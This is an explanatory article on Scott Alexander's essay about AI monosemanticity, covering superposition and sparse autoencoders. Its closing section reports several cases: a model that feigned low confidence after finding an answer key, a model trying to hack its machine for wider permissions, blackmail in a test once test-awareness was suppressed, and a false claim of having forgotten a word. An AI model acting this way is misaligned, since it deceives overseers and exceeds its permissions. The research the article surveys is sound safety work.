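# Scott Alexander's "God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity"

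## What is the essay about, and how does it explain superposition?

*God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* is an essay for lay readers about what goes on inside an artificial neural network. The blogger Scott Alexander published it in his newsletter, Astral Codex Ten, in November 2023. It explains two papers from the AI company Anthropic. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offered a theory of why the single units of a network are so hard to interpret, and tested it on very small networks. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used a second network to extract readable units from a small language model. Its publication on 4 October 2023 prompted Alexander's essay.

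Alexander opens by saying that, after talking to many people "much smarter than me", he "might, just barely, sort of understand this". He starts from the complaint that AI is a black box, explains the 2022 theory, and then turns to the newer paper and its most memorable example, a unit that stands for "God". He ends by asking whether the method could work on a model the size of GPT-4 or expose an AI that was plotting against people, and whether human brains store ideas in the same way.

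### From the "dog" neuron to the cat-and-car neuron

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. For each input, each neuron outputs a number called its activation, and a layer's activations form a list of numbers, or vector. Alexander first suggests the obvious way to read a network, which is to show it many inputs and note which neurons respond to each. If a neuron is active exactly when the input involves a dog, it probably represents "dog".

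He sees two problems with this. The first is that a large model has too many neurons to inspect by hand. An early copy of the essay gives GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, "over 100 billion neurons", while a later copy on Astral Codex Ten gives it "thousands or tens of thousands". Neither figure can be right for the whole network. The later one is too low, because the same essay counts 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller predecessor. The earlier one is too high, because Alexander's 2026 follow-up on Astral Codex Ten, *The Story So Far*, gives a modern AI millions of neurons, with trillions of connections between them. The error doesn't affect his argument, since millions of neurons are still too many to inspect by hand.

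The second problem is that a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Alexander's example is a neuron in an image model that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. A monosemantic neuron responds to only one thing, hence the "monosemanticity" in the essay's title.

Alexander goes too far when he says that deep in the middle of a network "there's nothing representing 'dog'". Elhage and colleagues list detectors for dog heads and for cars among the neurons that researchers have found in image models. Monosemantic neurons seem to be rare mainly in large language models. So a good theory has to explain why some neurons are monosemantic and others, often in the same layer, are not.

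### Five concepts in two neurons

A network with 1,000 neurons and one concept per neuron could hold at most 1,000 concepts. Alexander points out that even dogs would use up several, since the network needs "dog's face" and "that one unusual-looking dog" as well as "dog". According to the superposition hypothesis, networks spread each concept over a combination of neurons, which lets them hold more concepts than they have neurons. The technical term for what the network stores is a "feature", a direction in the space of a layer's activations that ideally stands for one concept.

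Alexander illustrates superposition with a pentagon, which shows how two neurons can represent five concepts. The activation of neuron A gives a point's horizontal position, and the activation of neuron B gives its vertical position. Each corner of the pentagon stands for a different concept, such as "dog", "apple", "heart" or "eye".

Each corner of the pentagon can be treated as the tip of an arrow of length 1 from the centre, with neighbouring arrows 72 degrees apart. To store "dog", the network sets its two activations to the coordinates of the "dog" arrow's tip. To read a concept back, it multiplies each activation by the matching coordinate of that concept's arrow and adds the results. Because the arrows have length 1, the sum is the cosine of the angle between the stored arrow and the concept's arrow. When only "dog" is active, the reading is 1 for "dog", 0.31 for the two neighbouring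 concepts, and -0.81 for the two far ones, which are 144 degrees away. The readings for the other four concepts are false and are called interference. The -0.81 is what Alexander means by the "weak sense" in which the network takes "dog" for "negative eye".

The same numbers account for the cat-and-car neuron. If the "dog" arrow lies along the axis of neuron A, that neuron has an activation of 1 for "dog" and 0.31 for each of the two neighbouring concepts. Anyone who watched this neuron alone would see it respond to three unrelated things. The concepts are still distinct, but they no longer line up one-to-one with the neurons.

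For the scheme to be useful, the network must remove the false readings. The output passes through a function called ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Subtracting a threshold of 0.31 from every reading first brings the neighbours to zero as well. This also cuts the true reading to 0.69, but longer arrows make up the loss. With arrows of length 1.20 and a threshold of 0.45, "dog" at full strength comes back as 1 and the other four concepts as 0. Elhage and colleagues found both adjustments, a slight negative bias and lengthened arrows, in the pentagons that their networks learned. However, a "dog" at half strength comes back as only 0.28, and one below about 0.31 comes back as 0.

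Readings can be wrong when two concepts are active at once. For example, if "dog" and "heart" are 144 degrees apart with "apple" between them, the stored vector is the sum of the "dog" and "heart" arrows. "Dog" and "heart" each read 1 - 0.81 = 0.19, while "apple" reads 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. This is the confusion Alexander describes, in which "dog" plus "heart" produces "apple". The threshold makes the error worse by removing the two true readings and leaving only the false one. The error is milder for neighbouring concepts, which make up five of the ten possible pairs. If "dog" and "apple" are active together, each reads 1.31 and the other three are all negative, so the true readings are too high but no false one appears.

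### Why rare concepts pack well

The pentagon is useful only if such collisions are rare, which depends on sparsity, meaning that only a few of many features are active on any one input. If each of the five features is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on only about 2% of inputs. If each is active half the time, that figure rises to about 81%, and the readings are mostly useless.

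Small trained networks behave this way. In one demonstration, Elhage and colleagues gave a network two dimensions to store five features of unequal importance. When all five features were always active, it kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. By the same arithmetic as before, two or more features are active at once on about 26% of inputs when each is absent 80% of the time, and on about 8% when each is absent 90% of the time.

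The ReLU is essential to superposition. In a linear network, every overlap between features adds to the error, whether positive or negative, and storing more features than dimensions never helps.

Real concepts do not occur independently; leashes, for example, tend to appear with dogs. When the researchers built such correlations into their data, the networks tended to use directions at right angles for features that occur together, which prevents interference, and opposite directions for features that never occur together, where interference does no harm.

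### The experiment with 400 features and 30 neurons

Alexander asks, "Do AIs really do it?" and turns to a larger experiment from the same paper. The network had to compress 400 features into 30 neurons and then reconstruct them. Each feature was a meaningless number in a synthetic input x, equal to zero with probability S (the sparsity) and otherwise drawn at random between 0 and 1. Because the researchers had made the data themselves, they knew the true features, which nobody knows for a real language model.

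The network has two steps:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The matrix W compresses the 400 inputs into 30 numbers, and each of its columns is the arrow for one feature. The same matrix, transposed, expands them again, and b supplies the thresholds. Training minimises the squared error between input and reconstruction,

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. In this experiment every feature had an importance of 1 and all were equally sparse.

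The graph that Alexander reproduces shows sparsity on the horizontal axis, increasing from left to right, and neurons per learned feature on the vertical axis. The researchers calculated the vertical value by dividing 30, the number of neurons, by the sum of the squared lengths of all the arrows. That sum is roughly the number of features learned, since a stored feature has an arrow of length close to 1 and an ignored one has an arrow of almost no length. At the far left the value is 1, so thirty features get a neuron's worth of space each and the network ignores the other 370.

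That line is an average. Elhage and colleagues also calculated the share of a dimension that each feature receives, which is the squared length of its arrow divided by the sum of the squared overlaps of all arrows (its own included) with its direction. For the pentagon above, this is 1 / (1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²), or 2/5. The shares clustered at a few fractions, each of which belongs to a geometric shape. All five that Alexander lists agree with the paper.

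| Shape | Features packed | Neurons per feature | Features that 30 neurons would hold | Overlap between features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 in 3 dimensions | 3/4 | 40 | -0.33 |
| Triangle | 3 in 2 | 2/3 | 45 | -0.50 |
| Opposite pair ("digon") | 2 in 1 | 1/2 | 60 | -1 |
| Pentagon | 5 in 2 | 2/5 | 75 | 0.31 and -0.81 |
| Square antiprism | 8 in 3 | 3/8 | 80 | mixed, some positive |

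A square antiprism is a cube with its top face twisted by 45 degrees. Even if the network packed its features as tightly as this shape allows, it would hold only a fifth of the 400.

The overlaps between features explain much of the order of the sequence, which Alexander presents as a curiosity. In the first three shapes every overlap is negative, so a feature that is active alone causes no false readings, because the ReLU sets negative values to zero. When two features are active together at full strength, each reads 0.67 in a tetrahedron and 0.50 in a triangle, while in an opposite pair they cancel and both read zero. Fairly dense data therefore favours the tetrahedron, and the shapes that use fewer dimensions per feature become worthwhile as features are active together less often.

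Alexander also notices that the line "stops for a while" at one neuron per two concepts, and wonders whether the network is repackaging everything. The researchers say the network uses opposite pairs over a wide range of sparsity because they are so effective. The reason may be geometric. In a space with n dimensions, at most 2n arrows can be arranged so that no two overlap positively, and opposite pairs reach this limit. Packing concepts more tightly produces false positive readings, which the network needs thresholds to suppress, as in the pentagon.

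The essay's retelling omits that several shapes can coexist at a given sparsity, in separate groups of dimensions, and that the network's features do not all change from one shape to the next together. For instance, five features in three dimensions form a triangle and an opposite pair at right angles to it. Each feature in the triangle gets 2/3 of a dimension and each in the pair gets 1/2, whereas an even split would give each 3/5. Features in different groups do not interfere with each other, so each feature in a pentagon gets interference only from the other four, however many features are active in other groups.

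The finding is well supported for networks of this kind. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reports in a comment published with the paper that his group replicated the plot. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI reproduced similar plots "with very little fuss".

### Where the sequence stops

Alexander writes that after the square antiprism, the network "gives up. Why? I don't know." Elhage and colleagues don't answer this either, and the question is not on their long list of open ones. They do partly explain why these shapes appear and not others. Under simplifying assumptions, the interference part of the loss resembles the Thomson problem, an old puzzle about how mutually repelling electrons arrange themselves on a sphere. The tetrahedron and the square antiprism are its solutions for four and eight electrons. The researchers suggest that arrangements in many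 dimensions may often be built from one-, two- and three-dimensional pieces, which would explain why familiar three-dimensional solids turn up in a 30-dimensional space.

Eight features per three neurons is not necessarily the limit. The paper derives a theoretical limit on how many features can be packed together from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. That limit rises as the features become rarer. Co-authors Tom Henighan and Chris Olah say in a comment that the shapes are often cleaner when there are more features and training runs longer. The point at which recognisable shapes stop appearing may therefore depend partly on the experiment's settings, though the paper doesn't test this.

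### What the pentagon leaves out

Alexander simplifies the theory by giving each concept a fixed point. For example, "dog" is neuron A at 0.5 and neuron B at 0, and "apple" is A at 1 and B at 0.5. In the paper, a feature is a direction, and the distance along it shows how strongly the feature is present, so a faint hint of dog and an unmistakable dog lie on the same line. Directions can also be added, which lets a network represent two things at once but sometimes leads it to confuse them. If Alexander's points are read as arrows from zero, "dog" and "apple" are only 27 degrees apart and would interfere badly, so the zero point has to be in the middle of the pentagon.

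The essay also uses the word "neuron" loosely here. The experiment applies no ReLU to the 30 compressed numbers, so one could rotate the whole arrangement without changing what the network does, and none of the 30 has a special role. Elhage and colleagues call them dimensions and usually reserve "neuron" for units that have a function like ReLU applied to them. They also trained networks with such units and found the mixture seen in real models. At moderate sparsity, the most important features had neurons to themselves, while less important ones shared.

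The largest simplification is the tidy geometry, and Alexander passes on a friend's warning not to expect pentagons and square antiprisms in GPT-4, which probably does "something incomprehensible in 1000-dimensional space" along the same lines. The researchers also thought the geometry looked almost "too elegant to be true" and judged it much less likely than superposition itself to carry over to real networks. The neat shapes depend on all the features being equally common and important. When the researchers made one of the five features in a pentagon about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the network dropped that feature and arranged the other four in two opposite pairs. In 1,000 dimensions, two random arrows typically overlap by about 0.03, a tenth of the overlap between neighbours in the pentagon, so a large network can fit in a great many features without any tidy arrangement.

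In his 2026 follow-up on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander replaced the pentagon with a simpler example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Three neurons form only three pairs, so pairs can represent no more concepts than single neurons could, but 100 neurons form 4,950 pairs. The 2022 paper describes a network that does almost exactly this. Given ten very sparse features and five ReLU neurons, it assigned each feature to a different one of the ten possible pairs of neurons. Each neuron therefore helps represent four features, which makes it polysemantic.

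## How does the essay explain Anthropic's method, and how accurate is it?

If a network stores each concept as a combination of neurons, researchers must find those combinations before they can read the network. To find candidates in a language model, Bricken and colleagues trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder. In his essay on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander briefly explains that the researchers trained a "512-neuron AI" to predict text, trained a second AI to predict the first one's activations, and told the second to posit a certain number of features. His explanation is accurate but omits the part that makes the method work.

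### How the autoencoder works

The first network was a transformer, the type behind GPT and Claude, but with only one layer. That layer had an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, followed by a block of 512 neurons. The researchers trained the network on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), then ran it on 40 million passages and recorded the 512 neurons' activations at 250 tokens in each. They trained the autoencoders on about 8 billion of these recordings. The resulting dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 features. Alexander gives the range as roughly 2,000 to 100,000, although one of his examples comes from the dictionary with 512.

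An autoencoder of this kind has two steps:

f = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)

x′ = Df + c

Here x is the list of 512 neuron activations and f is the list of feature activations, which has 4,096 entries in the dictionary that the researchers studied most closely. The encoder, E, and the thresholds, b, determine which features are active and how strongly. Each column of the decoder, D, is an arrow of length 1 that gives one feature's direction in the space of the 512 neurons. The decoder multiplies each arrow by its feature's activation and adds up the results. The offset c comes off at the start and goes back on at the end. Training adjusts all four together to minimise the average, over all the recordings, of

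L = Σⱼ (xⱼ − x′ⱼ)² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first sum is the reconstruction error. The second is the total activation of all the features, a penalty weighted by the constant λ. The arrows have a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce this penalty by making the arrows longer and the activations smaller.

Alexander describes only the first term. With that term alone, an autoencoder could reach zero error by giving each neuron its own feature that copies the neuron's activation. Every feature would then be exactly as polysemantic as the neuron it copied. The penalty would be high for this solution because the neurons in this model were active on nearly half of the tokens in random text.

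The pentagon from the 2022 paper shows how the penalty favors one description over another. Suppose "dog" is the arrow (1, 0), "apple" is (0.31, 0.95) and "heart" is (−0.81, 0.59), and the recorded activations are (0.31, 0.95). The decoder can rebuild this point exactly from "apple" at strength 1, or from "dog" and "heart" at strength 1.62 each. The reconstruction error is zero either way, so the two descriptions differ only in their penalty, which is λ for the first and 3.24λ for the second.

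The penalty works only if few features are active at once. For example, when "dog" and "heart" are both active at full strength, they give the same activations as "apple" at 0.62. The penalty is 2λ for the correct description and 0.62λ for the wrong one, so it favours the wrong one.

The omission confused at least one reader. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten who was "familiar with autoencoders but not sparsity" could not see how an autoencoder could do this, since autoencoders usually compress information. An ordinary autoencoder has a narrow middle layer, which prevents it from simply copying its input. A sparse autoencoder's middle layer is usually wider than its input, so the penalty has to prevent copying instead.

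### What does the "God" feature stand for?

Alexander's main example is feature 2663, which the paper's text doesn't discuss but which appears in the online browser Anthropic published with it. He reports that the feature's strongest activations are all on uses of "God", and that the top one is in a sentence from the ancient historian Josephus. When the feature is active, the model gives a higher probability to "bless", "forbid", "damn" or "-zilla" as the next token.

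Alexander takes "-zilla" as a sign that the model is too small to distinguish God from the first half of "Godzilla". A simpler explanation is that the feature represents the word "God" rather than the deity. Bricken and colleagues found many features that respond to a single token wherever it appears, such as "P" at the start of a word. A feature for the token "God" would raise the probability of tokens that often follow it, including "-zilla".

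A feature's strongest activations are also weak evidence that it is monosemantic, because many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic at the top of their range. The researchers examined the whole range of activations for four features, which they chose because those features were easy to check. One responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% at high activations. Alexander gives no such figures for the "God" feature, so his claim that it means "one specific thing" goes beyond his evidence.

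Alexander is right that a feature draws on many neurons. The Arabic feature has weights of at least 0.1 in magnitude on 27 of them, and its three largest weights are negative. But he is too quick to dismiss an AI-written summary of neuron 407, the largest contributor to "God", as "reading tea leaves". According to the summary, the neuron responds mainly to non-English text and sometimes to HTML tags. That is quite plausible for a polysemantic neuron, because the neuron that best tracks the Arabic feature also responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Neuron 407 can help to represent "God" even if it responds mostly to accented letters.

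### A bigger dictionary is not a bigger AI

Alexander predicts that in "an AI with more simulated neurons" the God feature would split in two, one for religion and one for monster names. He bases this on a diagram showing how features for the word "the" in mathematical writing split as the dictionary grows. The dictionary of 512 features has a single feature for "the" in mathematics, which makes words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely. The dictionary of 16,384 has one feature for "the" in machine learning, which makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, and another for "the" in abstract algebra and topology, which does the same for "quotient" and "subgroup".

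Alexander reports the split correctly, but he calls the two dictionaries the "smallest AI" and the "largest AI", which is the essay's main confusion. Both dictionaries describe the same AI. The researchers changed only the number of features available to the autoencoder, and the transformer's 512 neurons, weights and predictions stayed the same. Based on the diagram, a larger dictionary for the same small model might separate God from Godzilla, if the model already treats them differently. A bigger AI may well distinguish them better, but the diagram isn't evidence of that.

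The mistake probably comes from Alexander's picture of a small AI that simulates a bigger one. If the simulated AI had a definite number of neurons, the number of features would be a fact about the model, but in the experiment the researchers choose it. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that an ideal set of features exists and that smaller dictionaries give a coarser summary of it, though they accept that there may be no correct number.

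A larger dictionary can reveal real distinctions. The 512-feature dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, while the 4,096-feature dictionary had three. One responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The third puzzled the researchers until they noticed that it responded to strings that decode into readable text. Features merge as well as split when the dictionary grows, so the pattern is less tidy than the "tree" Alexander describes.

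Some of the new features may come more from the penalty than from the model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large enough dictionary would yield a unique and complete list of indivisible features. They trained eight dictionaries, with 768 to 98,304 features, on GPT-2 Small and moved features from larger ones into smaller ones. Some of the moved features improved the reconstruction, so they carried information the smaller dictionaries had missed. Others only repeated information that the smaller dictionaries already held in a different form.

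The researchers then trained another autoencoder on the feature directions of a large dictionary, to see whether those directions had parts. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The breakdown is incomplete, since the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation across all the directions, but it shows that many features in a large dictionary are compounds.

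The penalty favours such compounds. Suppose a model represents "blue" and "square" at right angles, each at strength 1. Two separate features incur a penalty of 2λ, while a single "blue square" feature, whose arrow points halfway between them, can represent both at strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. A large dictionary has room for every combination of colour and shape, and training favours including them. Alexander expects "God in Christianity" and "God in Judaism" to appear after the first split. Both could appear in a dictionary even if the model only ever adds "God" to "Christianity" or "Judaism". Bricken and colleagues considered this possibility for their many versions of "the". They thought the model probably uses some of the combined features, because these allow sharper predictions than adding two general ones.

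### What the figure of 412 counts

Alexander writes that the team "graded 412 real neurons vs. simulated neurons" and found the features "on average pretty interpretable". The conclusion is fair, but 412 is the number of activation intervals the researchers scored, not the number of neurons. They graded 162 features and neurons in total. They divided each one's activation range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals so that the strongest examples could not decide the result alone.

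Adam Jermyn, a co-author, did all the scoring without knowing which items were features and which were neurons. Each item could score up to 14 points, with up to 3 for Jermyn's confidence in an interpretation, 5 for how well the activations fitted it, 3 for how well the effects on the next token fitted it, and 3 for how specific it was. The median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about it, while the median feature interval scored 12. A gap that wide is unlikely to come from one rater's taste, although a second rater from outside the team would have made the absolute scores more convincing.

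The team also had Claude write an explanation of each feature and then use the explanation to judge which tokens the feature would make more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. In a second test, Claude used the explanations to predict when each feature would be active. As a control, the researchers shuffled the transformer's weights, which destroyed whatever it had learned, and trained a dictionary on the shuffled model. The resulting features had a higher median score than the trained model's features, largely because many of them responded to a single token and were easy to describe. A feature can therefore be easy to interpret without reflecting anything the model has learned.

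### Does the model use these features?

Alexander leaves out the experiments that address this problem most directly. The autoencoder is trained only on the 512 activations, not on what the model does with them, so a feature's effect on the output is an independent test. Bricken and colleagues subtracted the Arabic feature's contribution from the activations and ran the rest of the model. Its predictions of Arabic script got worse, while its prediction of a full stop improved. They also held features at high values while the model generated text, and the text matched the features' interpretations. These tests are better evidence for the method than the "God" example because they show that the model uses at least some of the directions the autoencoder found.

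The essay also doesn't mention how much of the layer's contribution the features capture. To measure this, the researchers replaced the 512 activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and checked how much worse the model became at predicting text. With 4,096 features, this did 21% as much damage as setting the whole layer to zero, so the features recovered 79% of the layer's contribution. A dictionary of 131,072 features recovered 94.5%. The researchers consider these percentages too generous, because a model with a whole layer set to zero is an especially poor baseline. Alexander's statement that they "successfully dissected" the simulated AI needs qualifying, because the 4,096-feature dictionary, which they studied most, missed at least a fifth of the layer's contribution.

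### Would a second run find the same features?

The last result Alexander reports does involve two different AIs. Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer that differed from the first only in its random starting weights, and gave each a dictionary of 4,096 features. They matched each feature in the first dictionary with the feature in the second whose activations correlated with it most closely over about 41 million tokens. The median correlation was 0.72. Alexander concludes that the two are "pretty similar", but he omits the figure needed to interpret 0.72, which is the 0.46 that the same comparison gave for neurons.

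Alexander's conclusion is reasonable for a typical feature, but it doesn't answer his question of whether the two would have "mostly the same 4,096 features". Half the features had a best match with a correlation below 0.72, and even at 0.72 one feature accounts for only about half the variance in the other. Several features in the first dictionary could also have the same best match in the second.

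The comparison varied the transformer and the autoencoder together, so it can't show which caused the differences. Later researchers kept the transformer fixed and changed only the seed, the number that determines an autoencoder's random starting weights. This let them compare the arrows directly. They usually counted two features as the same if the angle between their arrows was at most about 46 degrees (a cosine of at least 0.7).

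Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement between autoencoders than the essay suggests. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and matched their features one to one. Only 42% of the features in a small model, Pythia 160M, had a true counterpart, and 30% in the larger Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. Some of these unmatched features were easy to interpret, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

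However, these autoencoders were mostly of a newer type called TopK, which has no penalty and instead keeps a fixed number of the strongest features on each input, setting the rest to zero. Researchers developed such alternatives because the penalty makes activations too low. If a feature's true strength is 1, for example, the loss is smallest when its activation is 1 − λ/2. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues compared the types on GPT-2 in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). For their main experiment, they trained 96 TopK autoencoders that differed only in their seeds and called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs.

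| Source | Language model | Type of autoencoder | Features in dictionary | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | Penalty | Several sizes | 94% have a match |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | Penalty | 16,384 | 81% stable |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | TopK | 16,384 | 52% stable |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | TopK | 32,768 | 42% have a match |
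| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | TopK | About 131,000 | 30% have a match |

The percentages are not strictly comparable because the criteria differ, but the penalty clearly improves stability. Anthropic's 2023 autoencoders used it and the main dictionary was small, so they probably belong near the top of the table. However, in the comparison by Gerasimov and colleagues, the autoencoder with the penalty captured only 83% of the variance in the activations, against 89% for TopK at a similar sparsity. Paulo and Belrose also found that agreement fell as dictionaries grew, which makes it less likely that a big enough dictionary will settle on the true list.

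Features that don't reappear tend to matter less. Gerasimov and colleagues found that these features are active less than half as often as stable ones and respond more to surface details such as fragments of words. Removing them also harms the model's predictions much less. Stability is a useful check alongside interpretability, because when the researchers trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, automatic explanations of the features could still score well, but hardly any of the features were stable.

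Alexander wonders whether one run might represent God together with Godzilla while another separates them. The 2026 results suggest that something like this happens with the less stable features. Together, the arrows for these features span nearly the same region of the activation space in every run, but each run divides that region into features differently.

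## What did the essay claim for AI safety, and has it held up?

In his 2023 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander begins his safety argument with two AIs, one whose algorithm is "do the thing" and one whose algorithm is "trick the humans into thinking I'm doing the thing". As long as the trick works, an overseer who sees only the results can't tell them apart, so it would help to look inside the AI. Alexander takes *Towards Monosemanticity* as the first sign that people can do this, but names two obstacles. Researchers would have to train an autoencoder for a model the size of GPT-4, and someone would then have to interpret the millions of features it found.

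Alexander expects that other AIs would have to do most of the interpreting. In May 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 describe every neuron in GPT-2, with a mix of intriguing results and gibberish. He thinks a larger version of this, applied to features instead of neurons, would probably work for questions such as whether an AI uses racial stereotypes. Finding out whether an AI is plotting to kill everyone is harder, because an interpreter as capable as its subject might also be plotting and lie about it. His tentative solution is to use an interpreter that is too weak to plot but can still interpret a stronger model.

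Alexander links this to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a model to report the information it has even when its overseers can't check the answer. This is hard because an honest report can look the same as one designed to satisfy the overseers.

### Can a text predictor hide a plan?

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten asked what it could mean for a network that predicts the next word to plot humanity's downfall. Others replied, correctly, that it is easy to turn such a network into an agent by running it in a loop and letting it act on its own output. Next-word prediction is how the model learned, and it doesn't limit what the model's words can do once a program runs them as commands.

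By 2026 Anthropic had documented an agent doing roughly what Alexander feared, on a small scale. In his follow-up on Astral Codex Ten, he describes a test in which Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, accidentally found an answer key while exploring the machine it was running on. It gave the correct answer but expressed low confidence. The researchers used an activation verbalizer, an AI trained to describe another model's activations in plain English, and its description was that high confidence would "look suspicious". Alexander warns that verbalizers sometimes guess, but this description matched what the model did.

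Another commenter thought agents would be easy to understand because they write out their reasoning. Someone pointed out in reply that an agent can make errors in its written reasoning and still reach the right answer, so that reasoning isn't a full record of the computation.

Behaviour can also mislead when a model recognises a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed anyone in an Anthropic experiment designed to tempt it. When the researchers suppressed every concept they could find related to the scenario being fake, it resorted to blackmail 7% of the time. The suppression may have impaired the model in other ways, so 7% isn't necessarily its true rate. Alexander also notes that Anthropic's definitive solution to test recognition in Mythos was to make the tests less obvious. Behaviour is therefore more informative than his original argument suggests, as long as the test is realistic.

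### The 20-billion-parameter estimate

For the first obstacle, Alexander quotes an estimate by Bricken and colleagues for a layer of 10,000 neurons and a dictionary with 100 features per neuron, or 1,000,000 features. The encoder needs a weight from every neuron to every feature, which is 10,000 × 1,000,000 = 10 billion weights. The decoder needs another 10 billion, and the thresholds and offsets add only about a million, so the total is about 20 billion parameters.

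Alexander concludes that an interpreter for GPT-4 would have to be "around the same size" as GPT-4 and cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. The estimate doesn't support the claim about size, because it covers only one layer. In a transformer with the usual proportions, a layer of 10,000 neurons has 2,500 inputs and 2,500 outputs, so it has 2 × 2,500 × 10,000 = 50 million weights. The autoencoder would be 400 times larger than the layer it describes. One commenter suspected that the interpreter would have to be much bigger than the model it interprets, which is correct if every layer needs a dictionary of this kind.

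Alexander is closer to his source on cost. Bricken and colleagues warned that many features are rare, so the autoencoder might need much of the model's own training text to learn them. Training it could then cost more than training the model. A large autoencoder is not dangerous in itself, because it only converts activations into features and back. The worry about a lying interpreter applies to the language model that labels the features.

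Less than eight months after the 2023 paper, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They chose a different target, the residual stream, which is the list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to. This reduced the computation needed, because the stream is narrower than a layer of neurons. They trained three dictionaries on the stream at the middle of the model and counted a feature as "dead" if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

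| Features in dictionary | Dead features | Features active in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

Anthropic hasn't disclosed the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, so outsiders can't compare it with the size of the autoencoder, and the paper doesn't give the cost of training. But the largest autoencoder must have had more than 20 billion parameters. It has 67 million weights for each number in the model's residual stream, so it would pass 20 billion if the stream were 298 numbers wide, and even GPT-2 Small's is 768 wide.

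The method therefore works on a large model, but its coverage is poor. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations at one point in the network. In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company had found over 30 million features in this model, and that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. The largest dictionary had about 12 million features that were active in the sample, or roughly 1% of a billion. Some of the other, "dead" features may stand for concepts too rare to appear in the sample.

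### Would a feature map reveal a plot?

Claude 3 Sonnet had features for deception, secrecy, and biding one's time. When Templeton and colleagues held the secrecy feature at five times its maximum value, the model planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user. In another test, they asked the model to forget a word, which it can't do, and it claimed that it had. A feature for internal conflict was active just before this answer. When they raised that feature to twice its maximum, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget.

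These experiments show that the features affect behaviour, but an active feature is weak evidence of a motive. When the researchers asked the model harmless questions about itself, such as how it was feeling, one of the features that stood out represented an AI escaping human control and threatening humanity. An overseer who took that feature as a sign of a plot would have raised a false alarm. The researchers suggest that the model might use such a feature for something benign, such as explaining that its developers trained it to be harmless.

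Alexander's 2026 follow-up on Astral Codex Ten contains a better example, from the system card (a published safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview. The model had sometimes tried to hack the computer it was running on to gain wider permissions. Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder and found active features for security risks, unsafe code patterns and persistence after failure. According to Alexander, suppressing the first two made the model more aggressive because it had been using them in thoughts such as "This is a security risk, so I shouldn't do it."

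In Claude 3 Sonnet, by contrast, increasing the activation of a feature for unsafe code made the model write a program with a security flaw. Features with similar labels can therefore have opposite effects on safety, and researchers have to change a feature's activation to find out which effect it has.

### Do autoencoders beat simpler methods?

Researchers can use a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled activations, to detect a concept they already know about. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested whether autoencoders do better. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks and ran them mainly on Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google. For the autoencoder probes, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and trained a classifier on those. The five baseline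 methods used the model's activations directly.

"Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?" measured what a practitioner would gain from adding autoencoder probes to the available methods. For each task, the method that did best on validation data was then scored on new data. The score was the probability of ranking a random "yes" example above a random "no" example, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With plenty of balanced data, an autoencoder probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, and having the option slightly lowered the average score.

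The researchers expected readable features to help more when the data were poor. They tried as few as two training examples, classes as uneven as 5% to 95%, and random errors in up to half of the labels. Autoencoders gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions, and they often did worse than a standard linear probe when the test examples differed in kind from the training examples. In a task about the phrase "living room", for example, the eight selected features included one for mentions of living rooms and another for materials in scientific experiments. Using only the living-room feature raised the score on the altered examples by 0.024.

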